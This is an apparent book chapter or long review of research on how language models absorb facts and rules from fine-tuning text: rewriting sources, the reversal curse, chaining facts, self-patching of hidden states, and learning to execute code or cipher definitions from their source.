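| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

The average for reworded questions was 37%, but that figure combines failures to learn the answers with failures to extract them. The Gemini models hardly learned the training answers, so they had little to extract. The three OpenAI models averaged about 60%, and GPT-4o mini did well on both sets.

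The researchers also trained the models on changes to existing knowledge, such as revised medical guidelines and new names for programming functions. Accuracy on new questions about these changes averaged 19%. OpenAI's models could nearly always give a function's new name when asked the training question, but they used it correctly in code only 6–18% of the time.

A model could also score well on reworded questions despite overfitting. One model learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game in September 2024 was 103 degrees. When the researchers changed the date in the question to 2030, it gave the same answer.

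These results are now mainly of historical interest. Wu, Wu and Zou used the services' default settings on small sets of facts, and the companies disclosed little about their training methods. The main experiment also trained the models on questions and answers, so it tested whether they could handle a reworded question, not whether they could learn from a document. When the researchers trained OpenAI's models on plain statements of the news facts instead, the models did no better.

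### Rewriting a source at scale

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important but rare documents before training on them. Other researchers have since tried this with real documents and pretrained models. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model propose ways to study each document, such as making analogies or linking its facts to other knowledge, and then write new training text by following them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, used seven fixed instructions instead. These asked a model to explain key concepts, write case studies, discuss the text as two readers would, and so on. Each study compared its method with simpler kinds of rewriting:

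| Training text | Lin and colleagues: obscure facts from Wikipedia | Tang and colleagues: short Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 31.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | Not tested |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 89.6% |
| Varied study material | 63.3–66.3% | 91.3% |
| No further training, but the source in the prompt | 65.9% | 91.4% |

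In both cases, a model with seven or eight billion weights trained on the best rewriting answered questions as well as the same model did when reading the source. This required far more text than the source contained. Tang and colleagues generated about 120 million tokens from 200 passages, roughly 4,000 times the original amount.

Paraphrases were almost enough for Tang and colleagues but not for Lin and colleagues, likely in part because the two studies used different material. Tang and colleagues used short passages with questions whose answers are phrases from the text, and they rewrote each passage up to 3,200 times. Lin and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for current models, and their paraphrases soon stopped adding anything new.

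Repetitive rewriting was also a problem for a method that trains the generator with reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues found that the generator's output became very uniform and that accuracy levelled off at 74.2%, even with the same number of training tokens.

Longer documents are harder to learn from. On texts of about 5,000 tokens, Tang and colleagues raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 39.3% to 57.0%, even after expanding the source about 350-fold. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 265 books, which total only 1.3 million tokens and so are each about as long as a long article. Training on 455 million tokens of generated text about connections between the people, places and ideas in the books gave 80% of the improvement that came from having the books available during the test. Plain rephrasing quickly stopped helping.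 A textbook chapter is more like these texts than like the short Wikipedia passages on which Tang and colleagues reached 91%, so accuracy on a textbook would probably be lower.

Questions and answers may also lead a model to learn less of a text's exact wording. Choi (2026), in *Autolearn*, measured this by comparing a model's perplexity on a passage with its perplexity on a paraphrase:

ratio = perplexity of the paraphrase ÷ perplexity of the original

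The ratio rises if training improves predictions of the original much more than predictions of the paraphrase, which suggests the model has mainly learned the wording. Before training, the ratio for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was 2.20. Training on raw passages at a high learning rate halved the perplexity of the originals but raised the ratio to 2.94. Training mostly on questions and answers at the same rate lowered the originals' perplexity by 29% and raised the ratio to 2.47. At the lowest learning rate, training mostly on questions and answers lowered the ratio to 2.10, while training on raw text left it almost unchanged at 2.19.

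Of 21 questions about new facts, the model trained on questions and answers clearly improved on five and got worse on three. Choi used only 60 passages, 20 of them deliberately false, so the experiment is better evidence about how the two formats affect memorisation than about how much a model learns from them.

### Research papers, court opinions and medical cases

Most of these experiments test facts with short, simple answers, but a textbook explains ideas that depend on one another. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used documents that also do this: 12 computer science papers, 12 US appeals court opinions and 12 medical case reports. All were published after the training data for OLMo-2, an open family of models, was collected. Other language models rewrote each document as blog posts, textbook chapters and pages of questions and answers.

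The researchers trained OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights on the original documents, on the originals with nine paraphrases, or on mixes that included the new explanations. They gave every condition the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding explanations meant repeating the originals less often.

In one experiment, they resumed the original pretraining of the seven-billion-weight model and added the documents for 100 training steps. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts and about inferences from them. The last column gives the average log probability of the missing words in statements based on the original text. Numbers closer to zero are better.

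| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

The model trained only on explanations was the best at answering questions, but of the four trained models it was the worst at supplying the documents' own words. So text that helps a model recite a document is not always the text that best helps it answer questions. The improvements are also modest, and even the best model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about stated facts.

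The advantage of explanations grew with model size. The smallest model, with one billion weights, gained little from them, but the gains increased among models with seven billion or more. Textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages worked about equally well. Adding explanations also raised multiple-choice scores in five models from other families.

Lee and colleagues checked whether a strong model had added its own knowledge, or the answers to the test, to the explanations. The explanations contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did. Across eleven generator set-ups, they found no link between a generator's knowledge of these fields and how well its explanations taught them. The most effective explanations came from the model with the least knowledge of the subject. Explanations seem to help by presenting the same content in different ways, though these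 tests can't rule out every kind of added information.

Lee and colleagues also offer a reason why researchers disagree about paraphrasing. At small batch sizes, where each update draws on few documents, a model trained repeatedly on the original documents improved for about 20 exposures and then got much worse. Adding paraphrases prevented the decline. At larger batch sizes, the general text in each batch had much the same effect, so paraphrasing mostly lost its advantage. Allen-Zhu and Li used fairly small batches, which may have made paraphrasing especially helpful.

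Textbooks usually teach prerequisites before the ideas that depend on them. To test whether this helps a model, Lee and colleagues generated textbook chapters on the background to the papers and court opinions, leaving out the documents' new ideas. Adding the chapters to the standard training on originals and paraphrases greatly improved the model's performance on inferences. But a model trained instead on an equal number of extra tokens from the documents and their paraphrases did about as well on inferences and better on stated facts. Placing the background at the start of training was not consistently better than placing it in the middle or at the end, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that a model needs to read a textbook in order.

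The computer science papers in this study are closer to mathematics than biographies are, but most of its questions about them don't involve formulas, because the researchers told the question-writing model to leave out any stated fact whose answer contained mathematical notation. The study shows that a model can learn more about a technical document from explanations than from repetition, but it gives little indication of whether the same is true of equations.

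### When a stored passage is out of reach

A language model can memorize a text almost word for word and still answer hardly any questions about it. This happens when the model starts without relevant knowledge, each fact appears in only one wording and position, the model sees questions only after it has stored the facts, and the questions leave out the words that led up to the answer in the text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, varying the wording and order of the facts, or introducing questions earlier, prevented most of the failure.

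Pretrained models that are trained further on raw documents usually learn some of the facts well enough to answer questions about them, but they answer far fewer questions than they could with the document in the prompt. Training on many varied rewrites of a passage can close this gap when the passage is short and factual. For longer texts, the published methods have only narrowed it.

A mathematics textbook falls between these cases. It may define a term only once, but later chapters use the term in new sentences, and the exercises test it in other ways. If the subject is standard, the model has probably also read many other explanations of it. The invented operation ⋆ is closer to a single biography, because the model has only one page to learn it from. If a model trained on that page can't work out 8 ⋆ 5, it may be failing to recall the rule rather than making an arithmetic mistake. A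 researcher can check this by asking how ⋆ is defined, without using the page's wording. If the model can't answer that either, training another copy on several rewritten versions of the page would show whether the first had stored the rule in a form it couldn't retrieve when questioned.

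## Answering from a fact and reasoning with it

A model can answer every direct question about a fact and still fail to use it. Suppose a model trained on the chapter about Euclid's method can state the chapter's theorem about remainders on request. Someone then asks it to show that (15n + 4)/(10n + 3) is in lowest terms for every positive whole number n.

Replacing the larger number with the remainder keeps the greatest common divisor the same, so the theorem solves the problem in two steps. Dividing 15n + 4 by 10n + 3 leaves 5n + 1, and dividing 10n + 3 by 5n + 1 leaves 1, so the greatest common divisor is 1. But the problem mentions neither remainders nor common divisors, so the model has to retrieve the theorem without being asked. Researchers have mostly studied failures of this kind of retrieval with facts about people, genes and drugs, where they can control what the model knows.

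### Simple operations on known facts

In a second study of their invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that had trained on five shuffled rewordings of each person's biography and could already give almost anyone's birth date or major. They fine-tuned these models on questions that required one small operation on a fact, such as whether a person was born in an even month. They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked questions about the scores.

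In some training runs, half the examples included a short chain of thought that stated the relevant fact before the answer ("October; September. No."). The table shows accuracy on questions about held-out people after training on questions about 50,000 others.

| Question | Guessing | Trained and tested without the fact written out | Trained with it, tested without | Trained and tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
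| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| What remainder does the major's score leave when divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

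The model, trained on examples from 10,000 people, correctly classified months as odd or even only 75.9% of the time when it didn't write down the month, even though there are only twelve months to classify. When comparing majors, it did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million training examples. Extra training on extraction questions made little difference.

The difficulty arose when the model had to fetch a fact from its weights and operate on it before producing any text. Models can calculate without writing. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell, without stating the sum, whether two small numbers in its prompt added up to an even number. Writing the fact first puts it in the context, where the model can work on it like any other input.

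### Searching in reverse

Writing out steps did not help the model name a person from their attributes. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question gave all six attributes, and it improved only when some biographies in the training data put attributes before the name.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the same failure at about the same time in *The Reversal Curse*, which gave it its usual name. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model prompted with the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar asymmetry when they tested GPT-4 on real text. Given one sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time, but the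 preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time.

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to the order of the training text rather than to an inability to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

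Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that a four-billion-weight Gemma model still scored near 0% on reversed questions after ordinary next-token training on facts stated in one order. They then preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model had to predict the hidden words from what followed them. This raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45.0%, but accuracy was 0% when the celebrity's name was never among the hidden words. The model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse also looked no more closely related than its activity for two separate facts. It had apparently stored the reverse as a separate fact rather than learning a general way to reverse facts.

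In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences that carry no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data instead of reversed facts. A one-billion-weight model then answered up to 50% of reversed questions. Another of their example sentences, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", uses the reverse relation but doesn't name the husband.

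The reversal curse is therefore a weakness of one training method on text in one order, and not a fixed limit on language models. It may still matter for a textbook. A book usually prints a theorem's conditions before its conclusion, while someone writing a proof often starts from the desired conclusion and looks for a theorem that gives it. (This is different from assuming the theorem's converse, which may be false.)

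### Chaining two new facts

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a question requires two newly learned facts. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before training on these facts, six open models with one to eight billion weights could answer only 4–6% of questions about them.

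The researchers turned each fact into a question and answer, and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 facts at a time. They then asked two kinds of new question:

- A chaining question needs the answer to one fact in order to look up another. The model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test asks which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.
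- An intersection question asks what two things share. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and also carries propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin. The test asks which protein carries both drugs.

After training, the models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts. They answered 77–98% of the intersection questions but only 5–18% of the chaining questions. The intersection questions are much closer to recall, because the models had already learned to answer "ALB" when asked about either drug. For the chaining question, nothing in training directly linked the embryo to mecasermin.

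Neither increasing the model's size nor changing the amount of material closed the gap. When trained on anywhere from 100 to 10,000 facts, a three-billion-weight model recalled at least 98% of them but answered only 8–18% of the chaining questions.

To measure how much longer models take to use facts than to recall them, Dai and colleagues also trained four of the smaller models on the facts for one question at a time. With LoRA, the models memorised the facts for a chaining question after about 10 or 11 epochs. If they learned to answer the question reliably, they did so about 5 or 6 epochs later on average. By epoch 30 they answered 30–33% of the chaining questions. With full fine-tuning, the models memorised the facts in only 2 or 3 epochs, and their final accuracy ranged from 30% to 61%.

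These lags are approximate because the average time to memorise includes every run, while the average time to reliable use includes only the runs that reached it. Many runs never reached reliable use at all, which is a more serious problem. Once a model answers each training question correctly, its loss is close to zero, so further training does little to push it towards answering the combined question.

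### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside the models. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called that token's hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Self-patching moves one of these states to a different layer:

1. Give the trained model the chaining question and record the hidden state of the starting entity, "embryo", after every layer.
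2. Choose a source layer, such as layer 20, and a target layer, such as layer 12.
3. Run the same question again, but at layer 12 replace the state of "embryo" with the one recorded at layer 20.
4. Let the later layers continue as usual, and check whether the model now answers "mecasermin".
5. Repeat with every other pair of source and target layers.

The weights stay the same, and the prompt contains no new facts. In this example, the copied state goes through layers 13 to 20 a second time. If the model then answers correctly, its training had already given it the necessary information, but it had not used that information at the right point in its computation.

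Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer:

| Model | Biomedical: unpatched | Biomedical: best patch | Academic: unpatched | Academic: best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 54.2% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
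| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.8% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

Accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The most useful states came from an early and a late group of layers, and they worked when copied into the middle layers. Copying into the last layers had no effect. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts where the model can easily recall them, but not where its middle layers can use them to reason.

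Changes during training fit this account. The researchers repeated the scan at successive epochs on single questions that a model eventually learned to answer. At the moment of memorisation, at least one patch already produced the full answer in 73% of the runs with Llama 3.1 8B and 63% of those with Qwen2.5 7B. Without patching, the models answered in only 12% and 5% of these runs. As training went on, patching produced the answer at more and more pairs of layers, until the model needed no patch. When a model never learned to answer, the number of working pairs stopped growing before it reached that point.

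The size of the gains is less certain, because the method allows so many attempts at each question. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, which makes 1,296 pairs of layers to try per question, and the researcher must know the answer to pick the attempt that works. As a control, Dai and colleagues copied in the state of an unrelated entity, which raised accuracy only from 11.4% to 18.4%. But for this control they tried single layers instead of pairs, so each question got only 36 attempts. Some of the difference between 18.4% and 54.2% must come from the extra attempts.

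Comparing patches to different tokens gives better evidence that the entity's state matters. Among about 500 chaining questions that Qwen2.5 7B had failed to learn, patching the starting entity recovered 64%, while patching a random token recovered 14%. Even with the best patch, the models missed about half or more of the chaining questions, so misplaced information may be only part of the problem.

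### Changing how training stores a fact

If the information is in the wrong layers, training might be able to move it. Dai and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which pulls the entity's state in a middle layer towards its state in a later one:

L = L_answer + λ · ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

L_answer is the usual loss on the answer, and λ sets the weight of the second term, which is averaged over the entity's tokens. The middle layer is halfway through the model, and the late layer is three-quarters of the way through. Each update treats h_late as fixed, so only the middle state moves towards it. Training uses no chaining questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

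| Model | Plain fine-tuning | With the added term (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The added term helped in all twelve pairs of runs and hardly affected recall. Applying it to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, which supports the choice of position. But the improvement was small in absolute terms, and even the best model failed on more than four-fifths of the chaining questions.

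Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested Dai and colleagues' method on a different task and got worse results. Shi changed a fact the model had already learned, such as a person's citizenship, and asked a question that combined the change with another learned fact, such as who leads the new country. After plain fine-tuning, each of three models answered 30% of these questions correctly. After Dai and colleagues' method, they answered 23%, 11% and 25% correctly. The method also damaged unrelated knowledge. Llama 3 8B kept only 7% of the unrelated facts it had learned, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning.

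Shi agrees that the middle layers matter, but attributes the failure to the form in which fine-tuning stores the fact. A fine-tuned model learns to output "Japan" when asked for the person's country. But its later steps can find Japan's leader only if the phrase "her country" produces the same hidden state as the word "Japan", and fine-tuning barely changes the state that phrase produces.

When Shi trained the model to match the two states directly, accuracy rose to 71%, 62% and 63%, above the 51–54% the models had scored on the same questions with their original facts. The method hasn't been shown to work when both facts are new, as they were for Dai and colleagues. It is also unclear how to apply it to a theorem, which has no single word whose hidden state could serve as the target.

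### Facts learned alone and facts learned together

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found the same failure with more varied training. Dai and colleagues taught each fact through a single question, which might have explained why their models failed, but this study used 30 wordings of each question. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned which characters in a fictional saga were married to each other and where each spouse was born. The training also included worked examples of questions that combined two such facts about other characters. The models recalled the new facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance at naming the city where a character's spouse was born.

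Balesni and colleagues' models did well on the same questions when they could write out the steps. Chain of thought helped less in Dai and colleagues' study, where it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 12.4% to 39.0% on chaining questions but lowered it on intersection questions. But Dai and colleagues' models had trained only on short answers, and the scoring rejected any response without the label "Answer:". Balesni and colleagues' models had practised writing out steps during training, so their results are a better guide to what chain of thought can do.

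Balesni and colleagues also tried training the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, so that the model could look them up in order. This did not help, which suggests that where the facts are stored doesn't alone explain the failure.

Putting both facts in the same training document did help, and the model could then sometimes combine them without writing any steps. About 20% of the time, it could also combine a new fact with one it knew from pretraining. Both conditions are common in textbooks, where a theorem often appears close to its consequences and the model is already familiar with much of the surrounding mathematics.

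It may matter even more whether the book later uses the theorem. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts and on some two-step combinations of them. The model learned to answer new combinations if their second fact had served as a second step in training, but it always failed if it had seen that fact only on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that learning a fact on its own teaches the upper layers only to output the answer, not to reason from an intermediate result. Similarly, a model might not learn to reason with a theorem that the book states once and never applies.

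Longer training does not always make a model better at combining facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a small model trained on every token got better at combining two facts and then got worse, even though it could still recall both.

Most of these models are small by current standards, and size seems to matter for facts learned in pretraining. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu found that base models with up to eight billion weights could not reliably beat guessing on simple two-step questions without a chain of thought, even with the facts in the prompt. But *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, correctly answered 60% of two-step questions about well-known facts without writing any steps, while the older GPT-4 answered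 9.7%. One such question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. A model has probably seen these facts in many texts, so the result doesn't show that a large model could do the same with two facts from one new book.

### A theorem that the model doesn't call on

Unlike these facts, the theorem about remainders is used in a proof, where a model can write as many intermediate steps as it needs. Once it has written "15n + 4 and 10n + 3 have the same greatest common divisor as 10n + 3 and 5n + 1", it no longer has to hold that result in its hidden states. The failures on questions that must be answered immediately are therefore less of an obstacle for a model that reasons before it answers.

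The proof is harder in another respect. Dai and colleagues' question about mecasermin names the embryo and both relations, so a model that works in steps can identify what to look up first. The problem about the fraction doesn't indicate which theorem to look up. A model could write a long chain of thought, factor a few examples for particular values of n, and never mention remainders. Writing out steps helps with applying the theorem only after the model has retrieved it.

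A researcher could check for this by giving the model the problem on its own and then with the hint "use the theorem about remainders". If the model succeeds only with the hint, it has stored the theorem and can apply it, but doesn't recognise when to use it.

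## Turning a written rule into something the model can do

The fraction problem was hard partly because it didn't name the theorem it required. A request for 8 ⋆ 5 includes the rule's symbol, so a model trained on the page about ⋆ has an obvious cue for recalling the definition. It still has to turn that definition into a calculation, and a page without worked examples doesn't show how. Cook and colleagues studied this step by training models on the source code of short invented functions and then asking for the functions' outputs. They call the method programming by backprop, after backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change during training.

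One of their functions, Blaankle, has this definition in the programming language Python:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

The function doubles its input and takes the absolute value, which removes any minus sign. Blaankle(7) and Blaankle(−7) are therefore both 14. (Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, but a program generated these functions at random.)

### Two losses for one function

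Cook and colleagues define two losses, −log p(s | c) for storing a rule and −log p(y | c, x) for executing it. Here, the context c is the name Blaankle and s is its source code. If the input x is −7, the correct output y is 14. A model with a low storage loss and a high execution loss can write out Blaankle's code when asked but can't work out its output.

Examples of Blaankle's outputs would lower the second loss directly. Cook and colleagues tested whether a model could do without these examples if it learned from other functions how source code relates to outputs. They tried two training orders. In the order they call proactive, the model practises on some functions before it reads the code of others, and in the one they call retroactive, it reads all the code before it practises.

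### Practice first, then reading

With the randomly generated functions, the proactive order had three steps:

1. Practice: the model trains on the source code of 100 functions, along with 90 solved word problems about each.
2. Reading: it trains on the source code of 100 other functions, with no solved problems about them.
3. Test: it answers ten word problems about each function from the reading step.

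Suppose one of the practice functions, Trosk, subtracts 4 from its input and triples the result. The model trains on Trosk's code and on worked problems, such as applying Trosk to 9 by writing 9 − 4 = 5 and 3 × 5 = 15. Blaankle appears only in the reading step. The data include its code 30 times, each after a differently worded request, but never its output for any input. The test asks for Blaankle of −7. A model that has learned to run the function can write −7 + −7 = −14, take the absolute value, and answer 14.

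The inputs ranged from −50 to 49. A model that doubled the input without taking the absolute value would be right for exactly half of them, so a single correct answer about Blaankle would be weak evidence that the model had learned the whole rule.

Training on source code alone gave negligible to low accuracy. With the practice step, Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba, reached 37% on functions whose outputs it had never trained on. In the best case, training on a function's source code helped as much as training on 100 worked examples of running it. So a model can learn to execute a rule from its description, though 37% accuracy is well short of reliable.

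An earlier version of the experiment used Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights. Accuracy rose with model size and fell as the functions got longer. The models did better when they wrote out the steps, especially with longer functions. The two larger models could sometimes give the output immediately, which means they recalled several lines of code and ran them without writing anything down. The smallest model could hardly do this. Training on more functions also helped. The largest model did about as well after training on 100 functions as the smallest did after 800.

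Three details of the training made a large difference.

When the researchers mixed all the data into one training stage, the model needed to see each function's code more times to approach the same accuracy. They suspect the early repetitions were wasted because the model had not yet learned how code relates to outputs.

**Varied requests.** Llama 3.1 8B learned to run the functions only if the requests and introductory sentences around the code varied, though the code itself could stay the same. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the facts themselves had to appear in different words or orders. The requirement may be milder here because each function's name already stood close to its definition.

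The same model did much better when trained on code than on equivalent English descriptions. Blaankle's description states that it doubles the input and returns the absolute value of the result, which fully specifies the function. Code may make the sequence of steps easier to learn, but the difference could also arise because Llama's pretraining included a great deal of code. Cook and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

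The last result matters here because textbooks mostly state their rules in sentences and formulas. The experiment didn't test formulas, though a formula such as a² − 3b looks more like a line of code than a sentence does.

### Reading first, then practice

In the retroactive order, the model first trains on the source code of both groups of functions. It then practises on problems about one group, and the researchers test it on the other. This is more like a student reading a whole textbook before starting the exercises.

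Supervised fine-tuning on solved problems mostly failed to help with functions the model had not practised, while reinforcement learning did much better. After reinforcement learning, even the one-billion-weight model outperformed the eight-billion-weight model fine-tuned on solved problems.

Both methods in the comparison used a similar amount of material. Supervised fine-tuning used 90 written solutions per function. Reinforcement learning used 15 inputs per function, and the model made six attempts at each, or 90 attempts per function.

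To find out why reinforcement learning worked better, Cook and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance. It did much better than supervised fine-tuning but not as well as reinforcement learning. They conclude that a model benefits both from wrong answers to avoid and from practising on its own attempts rather than on someone else's solutions. They trained each model only once, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

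The result suggests that a textbook's answer key could be valuable even without worked solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the final answer, so the model could practice on the exercises in the key and get better at applying rules from the rest of the book.

### Ciphers, grammars and compositions

All the random functions look alike, so practising on some of them might teach a model only about that style of function. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o practise on common programming puzzles and then read the code for three invented ciphers. One, named Alice, shifts each letter along the alphabet by a fixed number plus the letter's position in the message. With a shift of 3 and positions counted from 0, CAB becomes FEG, because C moves three places, A four and B five.

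Before training, GPT-4o did not recognize the names of these ciphers and could not encrypt anything with them. After training on their code, it could encrypt messages with reasonable accuracy, although it had never trained on any messages encrypted with them. Practice with one kind of program had therefore carried over to another.

The researchers compared this with training on solved encryption problems. Most of the shifts in these problems were close to 13, with about 95% between 9 and 17, because 13 is by far the most common shift in real text. The model trained on these examples was more accurate at its best shifts, but the model trained on the code performed more evenly across all of them. Worked examples in a textbook can be lopsided in the same way, for instance if every quadratic equation has whole-number solutions, but a general rule also covers the cases they leave out.

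A later version of the study added context-free grammars, sets of rules for building strings of symbols. For example, the rule "S becomes ab or aSb" allows ab, aabb and aaabbb, but not aab. The models had to produce text that obeyed grammars they had only read. Separating practice from reading again worked better than mixing all the data. Unlike Blaankle, a grammar doesn't assign one correct output to each input, so the result extends the method beyond simple calculation.

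The hardest test used functions that call two other functions. For example, if a new function applies Trosk and then Blaankle, an input of 1 becomes −9 and then 18. The model has to recall three separate definitions to work this out. The Llama models sometimes succeeded when they wrote out the steps, but never when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o sometimes succeeded even then, though outsiders can't rule out hidden computation in OpenAI's service. These results look better than those for chaining two new facts, but the task is easier in one respect, because the new function's definition names both of the functions it needs.

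Throughout the study, models carried out instructions less reliably when they had learned them in training than when the instructions were in their context. Someone who needs Blaankle's value for only a few inputs would do better to put the code in the prompt.

### Earlier work on acting from descriptions

Before this study, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would act on a description in its training data. For *Taken out of context*, they wrote descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which gives the international calling code of any country. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the descriptions, then asked it an ordinary question in English and requested Pangolin's answer. To succeed, the model had to reply in German without writing out any reasoning first.

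When the training data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. Demonstrations of three other chatbots helped only when the training data also included the paraphrases. With both, larger models did better than smaller ones.

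Berglund and colleagues also found that even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as possible, but small models improved much less at acting on what they recalled. When the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best model scored 9%.

Another of their experiments may help explain why reinforcement learning works well after reading. They trained a Llama model to write film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. The prompt did not mention German. A model that had read about Pangolin discovered the bonus and soon wrote in German 88% of the time. A model whose training data did not mention Pangolin never found the bonus. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes tries, and here the description led the model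 to try German.

GPT-3 could already write German, so it only had to connect a name to that skill. Blaankle is harder because the model also has to learn a new combination of familiar steps.

The two-stage design has a precedent in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions, such as one stating that xyz is Cleopatra, and on questions about xyz with their answers. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

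The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with no questions. The model later answered questions about a new alias more accurately if the definition had begun with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was greater in larger models. Training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them about equally well, but it made more use of the ones that resembled definitions that had been useful before.

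One result doesn't fit this account neatly. When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did best with definitions that began with a third string it had never seen before. The researchers could not explain why.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the effect may come from the alignment of gradients. A gradient records how quickly a loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Let Lₛ be the loss on an instruction, L_y the loss on a result, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the simplest form of training, one small step that reduces Lₛ changes L_y by about

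ΔL_y ≈ −η ∇Lₛ · ∇L_y

where ∇Lₛ and ∇L_y are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero, and learning the instruction leaves the result as unlikely as before. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and the same step improves both. On this hypothesis, practising on Trosk and many similar functions would bring the weights to a point where making Blaankle's code more probable also makes 14 a more probable answer for −7. That would explain why the order of training matters, but for functions like Blaankle it remains a conjecture.

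### Descriptions without enough practice

Two other studies tested models that had read about a rule but had little or no suitable practice using it. In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) invented changes to functions in well-known Python packages, such as an option that makes a sorting function work in reverse. They trained small coding models on the documentation for one change at a time, then gave them programming problems that required the changed function. The table shows how often a model's first solution worked and depended on the change.

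| Model | Before training | Trained on the documentation | Documentation in the prompt | Trained on worked uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder v1 | 2.9% | 3.1% | 10.3% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder v1.5 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 29.4% |

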